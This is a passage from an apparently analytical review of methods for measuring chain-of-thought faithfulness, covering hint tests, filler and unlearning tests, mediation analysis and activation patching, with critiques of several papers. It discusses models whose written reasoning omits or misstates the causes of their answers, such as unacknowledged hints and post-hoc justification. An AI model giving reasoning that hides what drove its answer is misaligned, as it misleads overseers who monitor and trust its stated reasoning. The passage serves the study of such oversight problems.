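Newer measures still have trouble separating unfaithful reasoning from wrong answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested automatic measures against traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They scored the measures by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A detector that used only whether the final answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric, though not a language model prompted to act as judge. Among traces with wrong answers, which included 69 per cent of the unfaithful ones, no metric did detectably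 better than chance. The labels may have the same problem, since people may be more likely to call reasoning unfaithful when it ends in a wrong answer.

### Reading an unchanged or a changed answer

If the answer to the pen problem stays at 31 after 36 is changed to 46, the model may have repaired the error (a later section covers such repairs in an addition experiment). Repairing the error requires processing the line, so it would be wrong to count the unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning. Or the model may normally use the line but could still reach the answer another way, such as by working from the question again.

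*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) takes answers that stay the same after such edits as a sign that the answer does not always align with the written reasoning. That inference is safer when the model can't repair the text, but in the mistakes test it can, because it writes the remaining sentences itself. Those sentences may reveal a repair, for example if the model writes that the number should be 36, but the model may also correct the mistake without showing the correction in the text.

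A changed answer is ambiguous too. An answer of 41 suggests that the model used the altered number, but an answer of 17 may mean only that the edit disrupted its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues count both as changes. They judged at least 80 per cent of their inserted mistakes to be plausible, so up to a fifth may have confused the model simply by being odd, whatever the step's role. Truncation can also produce text the model would rarely write, such as an argument that stops halfway and goes straight to an answer.

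Two checks make a changed answer easier to interpret. The researcher can work out in advance what answer the edited reasoning leads to, then see whether the model gives it. The researcher can also make a harmless edit in the same place, such as a paraphrase, to see how often the answer changes anyway. Another option is resampling, in which the model writes its own alternative to a step. A later section compares resampling with other methods.

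### Where in the chain a step matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure changes in the model's confidence, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. They corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", and delete everything after it. They then compare the model's confidence in the correct answer with its confidence after the original chain. To reduce the risk that odd text disrupts the model, they discard corruptions that change the length by more than two tokens or to which the model assigns too low a probability.

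Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The score is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

NLDD = 100 × (original margin − corrupted margin) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the correct token led before the corruption, a score above 100 means that a wrong token now leads. A negative score means that the corruption increased the model's confidence in the correct answer.

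Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored about 96 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, DeepSeek scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6, although both answered every puzzle correctly. Gemma answered 99 per cent correctly and scored −52.5.

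They interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning that distracts the model from an answer it has already computed, but the design allows other explanations. For example, one of their corruptions changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the puzzle's correct answer is "False", a model could become more confident in that answer because it read and used the negative sentence.

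The best-known result of the study is what Ye and colleagues call the reasoning horizon, the step at which corruption does the most damage on average. They place it at 70 to 85 per cent of the chain's length and report that later steps have little or even negative influence. Their own figures vary more than that:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
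| Dyck-n (matching brackets) | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The horizon ranges from 63 to 100 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and only three of the nine results lie between 70 and 85 per cent. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so no later steps exist whose influence could decay.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for a later step may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient, so a fall in influence does not show that the later steps are a justification written after the fact. Once the pen trace contains 36 and the 5 pens given away, a final sentence restating the result adds little, but a faithful account could still include it. Their edit also introduces an error and removes all later text at the same time. Cutting the chain at the same place without adding an error would help separate the effects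 of these two changes.

### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, keep the rest of the chain in place. They remove one sentence at a time and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the original answer. Their combined score is

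SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In the paper's example, a chain has six sentences. Removing either one of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough to recover it. Necessity is 2/6 and sufficiency is 1/6, so the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or about 0.28. The test needs only text access and costs $1 to $2 per model and task, so the paper could cover sixteen models, including commercial ones, on up to six tasks.

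| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it improves accuracy little and contains few necessary steps, and they apply the term to GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews. The reasoning of o4-mini and the R1 models contains many necessary steps, which they attribute to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They call Kimi-K2.5's reasoning "scaffolding", an intermediate case. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 2 per cent when it answered directly and 96 per cent when it reasoned, yet removing a single sentence almost never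 changed its answer.

High sufficiency is hard to interpret because the prompt still includes the question. When GPT-5.4 classifies a film review from one sentence of its reasoning, it can also read the review. Its sufficiency of 98.2 per cent may therefore show only that the model can classify reviews without the reasoning, which is the problem Bentham and colleagues raised.

The figures for o4-mini are suspicious for the opposite reason. A review is either positive or negative, so even a guess should match the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6 per cent suggests that many replies were empty or that the software could not read them. If the software counted those replies as different answers, this would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. Kimi's direct answers raise a similar doubt, since it scored 0 per cent on the same two-way choice in a follow-up check. Basu and Chakraborty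 found one such fault in their software. On a task of sorting news by topic, correcting how the software read the answers cut Claude's necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

Low necessity is also ambiguous, because a chain may contain the same information more than once. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this cannot explain GPT-5.4's result. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1 per cent, would need at least 1,000 routes to classify a review, which is absurd. But the inequality actually means that k can be at most 1,000, and two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero. For example, a trace for the pen problem could subtract 5 from 36 and also add two full boxes of 12 to the 7 pens left in the third. Removing any one line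 would leave a complete route to 31, even if the model had used both routes. Removing several sentences together would be a better test for such redundancy.

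## Answers that fail the hint test, re-examined with other measures

Low scores on the hint test are part of the evidence for a broader claim, that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In a 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must be relevant, meaning that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. The reasoning should also be logically sound, though they apply this condition less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly. They don't expect the text to report every internal computation.

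They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. GPT-4o counted 217 that relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, either in the main method or in a safety argument. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, whose final version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They accept that some chains of thought are unfaithful and argue only that leaving out the hint does not prove that one is. To support this, they rescored chains of thought that had failed the hint test, using other measures.

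### Scoring the failures again

Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models, using two sets of science questions (ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA) and a set of yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA). The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, and black squares. The squares marked the correct option in four worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. In every combination of model, task and hint, about 80 per cent or more of the traces that followed the hint failed to acknowledge it. Two larger models acknowledged the professor hint somewhat more often, with failure rates as low as 65 per cent.

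They then applied two more tests to the failures. In the filler test, they replaced the reasoning with "..." and passed the trace if the answer changed. In the other test, FUR, they trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step and passed the trace if the model's answer without written reasoning changed. They ran FUR only on the smaller models. The counts below combine the tasks:

| Model | Hint | Failed the hint test | Passed the filler test | Passed FUR |
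|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Metadata | 2,912 | 466 of 2,912 (16%) | 508 of 2,089 (24%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Black squares | 161 | 77 of 161 (48%) | 37 of 81 (46%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Professor | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Metadata | 253 | 111 of 253 (44%) | 89 of 132 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Black squares | 212 | 102 of 212 (48%) | 82 of 95 (86%) |
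| Llama-3-8B | Professor | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Metadata | 1,704 | 71 of 139 (51%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Black squares | 156 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Professor | 193 | 17 of 193 (9%) | not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | 659 | 1 of 659 (0.2%) | not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Black squares | 38 | 14 of 38 (37%) | not run |
| Qwen-3-32B (reasoning) | Professor | 165 | 44 of 165 (27%) | not run |
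| Qwen-3-32B (reasoning) | Metadata | 312 | 36 of 306 (12%) | not run |
| Qwen-3-32B (reasoning) | Black squares | 116 | 71 of 116 (61%) | not run |

Many traces that failed the hint test therefore passed another test, as Zaman and Srivastava claim. But combining results across tasks hides some clear failures. On StrategyQA under the professor hint, all 83 of Gemma's traces that failed the hint test also failed the filler test and FUR.

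The Llama-3-8B rows show a different problem. Only 273 of the model's 2,503 failures were usable in the filler test, largely because the model often wrote nothing, or only repeated end-of-text markers, when the prompt contained a hint. An empty trace fails the hint test because it doesn't acknowledge the hint, but it makes little sense to count it as unfaithful when it contains no reasoning.

The filler results also depend on the strength of the hint, because the hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is removed. A model that can copy the answer from a metadata tag doesn't need the written reasoning, which would explain why only one of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 metadata traces passed.

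The black-squares hint is so weak that some of the switches attributed to it may have happened by chance. On ARC-Easy, Gemma switched to the marked option on only 69 of 2,376 questions. If Gemma switches answers by chance as often as Chua and Evans's models did (1 to 5 per cent of the time), and a third of those switches land on the marked option, chance would account for between 8 and 40 of the 69. The hint would not have influenced those answers, so there would be no influence for the reasoning to disclose.

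### How FUR removes a reasoning step

When researchers delete a fact from the written reasoning, the model may still supply it from memory. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the fact from the model's weights instead. The paper uses "contextual faithfulness" for whether the answer depends on the written text, and "parametric faithfulness" for whether the text matches the knowledge and computation in the weights. The method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps), tests parametric faithfulness.

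One trace in Zaman and Srivastava's paper contains the step "Fossilized wood indicates a past presence of trees." To make the model unlearn a step like this, the researchers train it for five rounds to make that sentence less probable at that point, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. They update only one matrix in each MLP, because earlier research suggested that this matrix stores facts. They then ask the model to answer the question again directly. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and one faithful step is enough for the whole chain to pass. They restore the original model before testing the next step.

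Tutek and colleagues use three controls:

- Efficacy is the proportional fall in the step's probability, adjusted for length. They do not aim for 100 per cent, because making a sentence impossible would probably damage the model's fluency.
- Specificity is the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stay the same.
- To check general ability, they compare scores on MMLU before and after unlearning.

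For Llama-3-8B on a set of harder science questions, efficacy was 43.2 per cent and specificity was 98.3 per cent. The MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

Tutek and colleagues describe the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. The share is a lower bound only if the other answers changed because the model lost the content of the step. They state this assumption, and it is the weakest part of the method.

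The score depends heavily on how strongly the researchers train the model to unlearn. When Zaman and Srivastava tested settings for Gemma on ARC-Easy, 26.7 per cent of chains passed at one learning rate, and specificity, the share of answers to other questions that stayed the same, was 96.5 per cent. Doubling the learning rate raised the pass rate to 80 per cent and lowered specificity to 88.6 per cent. At ten times the original rate, every chain passed, but almost half the answers to other questions changed. Zaman and Srivastava chose the setting with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at 95 per cent or more, which is sensible but arbitrary.

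Even when specificity is high, a chain can pass falsely, because unlearning any one of its steps might change the answer by chance. In the main experiment with the professor hint, Gemma's specificity on ARC-Easy was 92.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent threshold, so unlearning one step changed 7.5 per cent of answers to other questions. The chains that Tutek and colleagues used to check general ability had about five steps each. If Gemma's chains were about as long and each step had an independent 7.5 per cent chance of changing the answer, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.925⁵, or 32 per cent, close to the reported pass rate of 33.6 per cent.

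The calculation is crude, since the same few unstable questions may change every time. It also can't explain why 94.1 per cent of chains passed for Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA, where specificity was 97.9 per cent and the calculation gives only 10 per cent. But hinted answers may be easier to disturb than ordinary ones, because the model gave a different answer before it saw the hint. A better control would make the model unlearn an unrelated sentence and check whether the same hinted answer changes.

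### Two tests that rarely admit the same trace

FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. A trace passes the filler test only when replacing the reasoning with "..." changes the answer. Although the two tests use slightly different prompts, a trace that passes the filler test will usually be ineligible for FUR.

The published counts fit this. For Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA under the professor hint, 56 of 68 traces failed the filler test, and the same number were eligible for FUR. The match is looser elsewhere. Of Gemma's 1,181 professor traces on ARC-Easy, 531 passed the filler test and 711 were eligible for FUR, so at least 61 passed the test and were also eligible.

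Few traces can therefore have evidence of faithfulness from both tests. Of the 280 Llama-3.2-3B traces that failed the hint test under the professor hint, between 140 and 222 passed at least one of the two, depending on how many passed both in each task. That still supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument against relying on the hint test alone, but the two results are not independent confirmations that the same traces are faithful.

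In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on the others improved too. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored each with the chosen measure, and trained the model either to prefer the best over the worst or to imitate the best. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They left out the hint test because its score depends so much on how the judge decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

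Training on a contextual measure improved the FUR score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on FUR improved the contextual measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on the logic questions, though the logic count excludes one model that responded badly to imitation training. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target. They score contextual tests by how far the original answer's probability falls, so a chain can score well even if corrupting its text doesn't change the answer. The FUR score requires the answer to change after unlearning.

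The contextual measures did not always improve together. Training on one of the four text edits improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. The tests for inserted mistakes and paraphrasing reward opposite responses, and training models to react to inserted mistakes made their response to paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases.

The gains were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training, on scales at least one point wide. Greater confidence may explain some of them. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration, and if a model assigns its answer a higher probability, that probability can fall further when researchers corrupt the text.

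One example shows how a model's stated reasoning might score better without being more truthful. Asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a spa trip" but wrote that a spa's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it chose the same answer and wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which promotes health. The reasoning now supports the answer, but so would a justification written after the choice. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is valid, and note that no gold standard exists to check them against.

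### One acknowledgement in sixteen samples

Zaman and Srivastava also ask whether a model that leaves out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They reason that further samples should sometimes mention the hint if the model left it out because it had to summarise, but not if the model can't or won't describe the hint's influence.

For each question they drew 128 samples with the hint and kept the n samples that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, the score is

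faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The score is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples acknowledges the hint. Suppose 64 samples switch and 4 of them acknowledge it. Then faithful@1 is 6 per cent, but faithful@16 is 69 per cent.

Under the professor hint, Gemma's average rose to nearly 90 per cent at 16 samples. The other two small models rose more slowly and stayed below 50 per cent. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the scores of most models hardly rose. The main exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA and Qwen-3-32B on both of its tasks, where scores rose with more samples under all three hints.

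Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure might just select the occasional samples in which a model acknowledges the hint. They argue that this is unlikely to be the main explanation because the score rises steadily with k and the professor curve looks so different from the other two. Neither point is convincing. The chance of finding at least one acknowledgement rises with k as long as samples sometimes contain one, and the difference between hints could come from different rates of acknowledgement per sample. If each sample has an independent 13 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint, faithful@16 is about 89 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it is under 2 per cent.

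The judge, a language model called gpt-oss-20b, also makes errors. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces by hand, and their error figures imply that 16 acknowledged the hint. The judge found 5 of those and wrongly counted 9 of the other 84 as acknowledging it. If it made independent errors at that rate on 16 traces that never acknowledged the hint, it would pass at least one of them 84 per cent of the time. The nearly flat metadata and black-squares curves show that the errors can't be spread evenly over all traces. They are more likely where the model mentions the professor in passing, which is where faithful@k rises most. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler test and FUR on traces with no hint-related words and got similar results, but they didn't do this for faithful@k.

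Suppose, though, that the judge was right and one sample in sixteen does acknowledge the professor. Then the model can sometimes report the influence, and it is more plausible that the professor also influenced the other fifteen samples, which all moved to the same answer. But those fifteen still don't acknowledge the professor. A user normally sees one trace, so the rate at k = 1 is the one that matters to them. An investigator who can draw many samples has more use for faithful@16, but only if they can recognise the one faithful sample without already knowing about the hint.

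The result also gives little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is "due to tight token limits", because Zaman and Srivastava gave the models more attempts without raising the token limit for each one. They had considered longer outputs but decided against them, since a model may stop early anyway and forcing it to continue may produce text unlike what it would normally write.

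### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

The most informative part of the paper measures how much of the hint's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava record the probability of the hinted answer while changing the prompt and the reasoning separately. Let x be the question without the hint and xₕ the question with it. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint and cₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaged over questions,

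natural direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

natural indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the model's original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt but insert the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint.

In the pen problem, the teacher's hint suggests 29. Invented probabilities for that answer might be:

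| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.40 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.35 |
| Hint | Written with the hint | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The remaining 0.15 is an interaction, which appears only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present. For example, the line "3 boxes hold 34 pens" might have a larger effect on the model's answer when a teacher has also said 29.

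Because the hint and the reasoning interact, the share of the effect that passes through the text depends on whether the hint is in the prompt. The hinted reasoning adds 0.25 (36 per cent of the total) without the hint and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 (57 per cent) with it.

Under the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on the two science tasks, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which fits the filler results, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models use this subtle hint implicitly while reasoning. But answers that switched by chance could produce the same pattern. If the squares had no influence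 and the model happened to write different reasoning, that reasoning would account for the new answer.

The hinted reasoning also lowered the combined probability of the other options, which Zaman and Srivastava treat as a second way for the text to influence the answer. The two effects may be mostly the same. If almost all the probability is on the listed options, raising the probability of one has to lower the total for the rest.

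Qwen-3-32B behaved differently with metadata. Its indirect effect was negative on both tasks, so without the tag in the prompt, the reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its original reasoning did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a reasoning model's text may suppress the influence of implicit hints. Alternatively, the text may have argued for a different option before the model gave the answer in the tag. In that case, a reader who followed the reasoning would mispredict the model's answer.

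To see whether the hint was active inside the models, Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into the words they would predict. While models wrote text that did not mention the hint, words such as "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five predictions, often near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", or at the start of numbered steps. Zaman and Srivastava looked for positions where this happened, so the patterns don't show how common it was. The patterns also don't show that the hint influenced the text at those points, and the indirect effect is stronger evidence of influence.

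An indirect effect shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but that reasoning may still mislead. If the hint, a teacher's opinion, leads the model to write 34 instead of 36 and the model then subtracts 5, the hint changes the answer through the reasoning. The reader sees a multiplication error but isn't told that the teacher's opinion caused it.

A nonzero indirect effect doesn't rule out purely post-hoc reasoning either, although Zaman and Srivastava say it does. Suppose the model settles on 29 as soon as it reads the hint and then writes an argument for 29. When researchers give that argument to the model without the hint, it may still be persuasive enough to raise the probability of 29. The test would then find an indirect effect even though the argument had no effect on the answer in the original run. Some of the traces printed in the paper also end with a sentence stating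 the answer. If the researchers left those sentences in, the model may have copied the answer from them.

### Incomplete or misleading

Zaman and Srivastava think most answers that fail the hint test are incomplete, which they consider unavoidable when a short text summarises a large computation. They also worry that developers who use the hint test to measure faithfulness will train models to mention planted hints rather than to reveal the influences that matter in practice.

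Both concerns are reasonable, but the need to summarise does little to justify leaving out the hint. A good summary leaves out minor factors first, and apart from chance switches, the hint was decisive in every case that the test scores. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be selective, but under their conditions this reasoning is unfaithful because it omits a critical cause.

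Traces that fail the hint test don't always omit the hint. With the professor hint on OpenBookQA, Qwen-3-32B switched to the professor's answer 84 times, and the judge failed 55 of those traces. Yet Zaman and Srivastava had to leave this combination out of their mediation analysis because every trace contained hint-related words. The failed traces apparently mentioned the professor or the university but, according to the judge, didn't say that the opinion influenced the answer. Some of those 55 verdicts are probably errors by the judge, but a lack of space can't explain the other failures.

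The two sides are closer on other cases. Barez and colleagues call reasoning that hides the effect of a hint "actively misleading", but they call reasoning that omits an internal shortcut "lossy, not false", which is almost Zaman and Srivastava's position. Barez and colleagues' own example of a shortcut doesn't fit that description well. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. This explanation omits the shortcut and also describes a procedure that the researchers did not find.

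In their revision, Barez and colleagues answer Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That is a fair point about medicine or law, where one misleading explanation can do harm, but it doesn't settle how to score a trace that omits a hint.

An OpenBookQA question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model writes that the path must be complete and correctly answers "closed". With the metadata hint, it writes that the path must be "unobstructed" and answers "open". If the argument about obstruction helped produce the second answer, that trace might pass the filler test and its text might have a large indirect effect. Neither result would show that the model had started arguing for "open" because of a tag in the prompt.

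## Activation patching and text editing compared on the same reasoning steps

A text edit changes the words the model reads. Activation patching leaves the words alone and replaces the activations the model has computed for chosen tokens at one layer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied both methods to the same reasoning steps. For the larger of their two models, the answer followed an altered step 88.2 per cent of the time after a text edit but only 76.9 per cent after a patch. They conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the written steps. That conclusion holds only if the patch fully replaces the step, which is doubtful.

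### How a patch works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model processes the landmark, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
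3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activation at one token and layer with the saved one. The layers above then work from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other tokens and layers.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect, because a patch has no effect where the two runs have identical activations. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model stores the prompt's language, not where it stores the landmark.

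For the fourth step, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend comparing logits. Let d be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching effect is

(d after the patch − d in the Colosseum run) / (d in the Louvre run − d in the Colosseum run)

If d is −4 in the Colosseum run, 4 in the Louvre run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda also found that results depend on how the researcher makes the second prompt. Some earlier experiments added random noise to the landmark's tokens instead of replacing the landmark with another. In a test of factual recall, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it would not normally reach. The same concern applies to off-distribution text.

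A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is hard to interpret. If the model holds the same information in two places and either is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one won't change it. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup attention heads, which become active when a researcher disrupts other heads. In one experiment they cite, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

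### One item under both tests

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built a lookup task from facts of the form "The r of X is Y", using invented names so that the model could not answer from memory. Each question gives a starting name and two to six relations to follow, called hops. They wrote 50 questions for each number of hops and told the model to state every intermediate name after "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on.

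An invented two-hop question might ask for the rival of the mentor of Dalvo. The prompt contains these facts, along with some irrelevant ones:

- The mentor of Dalvo is Brenik.
- The rival of Brenik is Sorpa.
- The rival of Quilm is Ondra.

The model writes "Step 1: Brenik. Step 2: Sorpa. Answer: Sorpa." This answer does not depend on the third fact, but that fact determines what the answer should be if the first step changes to Quilm.

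For the text edit, the researchers replace "Brenik" with "Quilm" in the first step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. For the patch, they first run the model on an altered prompt where Dalvo's mentor is Quilm, so the model itself writes "Step 1: Quilm", and they save the activations at that name. Then they return to the original prompt and the original first step, replace the activations at "Brenik" with the saved ones, and let the model continue.

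| | Text edit | Patch at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Original | Original |
| Name written in Step 1 | Quilm | Brenik |
| Activations at that name | Computed from Quilm in every layer | Brenik below layer 8, Quilm from layer 8 upwards |
| Predicted answer | Ondra | Ondra |

In both tests, an intervention succeeds only if the answer changes to Ondra. An answer that stays Sorpa counts as unchanged, and a change to any other name counts as disrupted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made 1,000 altered prompts, one for every step of every question, and used a program to check that the facts in each prompt led to the predicted answer. They then kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly and in the right format without any intervention.

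### The rates for Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, passed that filter on 224 of the 250 questions.

| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the name in the underlying fact | 83% |
| Patch the written step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations at a random position, layer 8 | 11.3% |
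| Patch after the model has written its answer | 0% |

The last two rows are control interventions. The patch after the answer comes too late to change anything, so a rate above zero would have meant a fault in the software. The random-position patch inserts the activations for Quilm somewhere other than at a step. It still produced Ondra 11.3 per cent of the time, but the much higher rate at the step shows that the position matters. In another control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane took a name from a different question, one that was absent from the current facts, and patched it in. The model answered with that name in 1 to 15 per cent of cases.

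They also compared the layer-8 patch and the text edit case by case. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. Their figures imply that both succeeded in about 640 of 851 cases and both failed in about 86. Chance can't explain a split of 111 to 14, so the two methods differ on this task.

### Whether text editing overstates faithfulness

The difference shows an overstatement only if the patching rate is closer to the truth, and the control that patches the underlying fact gives a reason to doubt this. Because the names are invented, the model needs the facts in the prompt to get the right answer reliably. A patch that completely replaced "Brenik" with "Quilm" in the first fact should therefore lead to Ondra nearly every time, apart from mistakes in the later lookup. The patch used in the control failed to produce that answer in 17 per cent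 of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83 per cent as an upper bound for any intervention, and say that patching the written steps reaches about 96 per cent of it, though 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93 per cent. Text editing reached 88.2 per cent, so the 83 per cent can at most be a limit on this kind of patch, not on how often the answer follows a changed step. If patches on the steps fail as often as patches on the facts, the corrected rate would be 76.9 / 0.83, or about 93 per cent, which is higher than the text-edit rate. This correction is crude, since the two patches may fail for different reasons, but it shows that imperfect patching could account for the whole gap between patching and text editing.

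A patch at layer 8 is incomplete by design, because attention in the layers below can still read the original name when the model generates the second step. Patching at layer 4 leaves the original name in fewer layers. Its success rate was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that patching the earliest layers is close to swapping the word itself, so they report layer 8 as their main result. They also note that some names have more tokens than others, so a patch may cover only part of a name.

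A model that reads "Quilm" and looks up Quilm's rival is using the written step. Their objection to text editing, that the model may simply be re-reading a transcript that no longer fits the facts, doesn't change this. Text editing would overstate faithfulness if the model normally reached Sorpa by another route and followed the text only after the edit. That could happen, but a patched model might also follow Quilm only because of the intervention, so the patching rate can't show whether text editing overstates faithfulness. Checking the 111 cases in which only the text edit worked would be more informative. If patching the underlying fact also failed in most of them, the patch would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

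The difference is reversed in an addition experiment described in a later section, where patching produces more counterfactual answers than text editing.

### Longer chains and a smaller model

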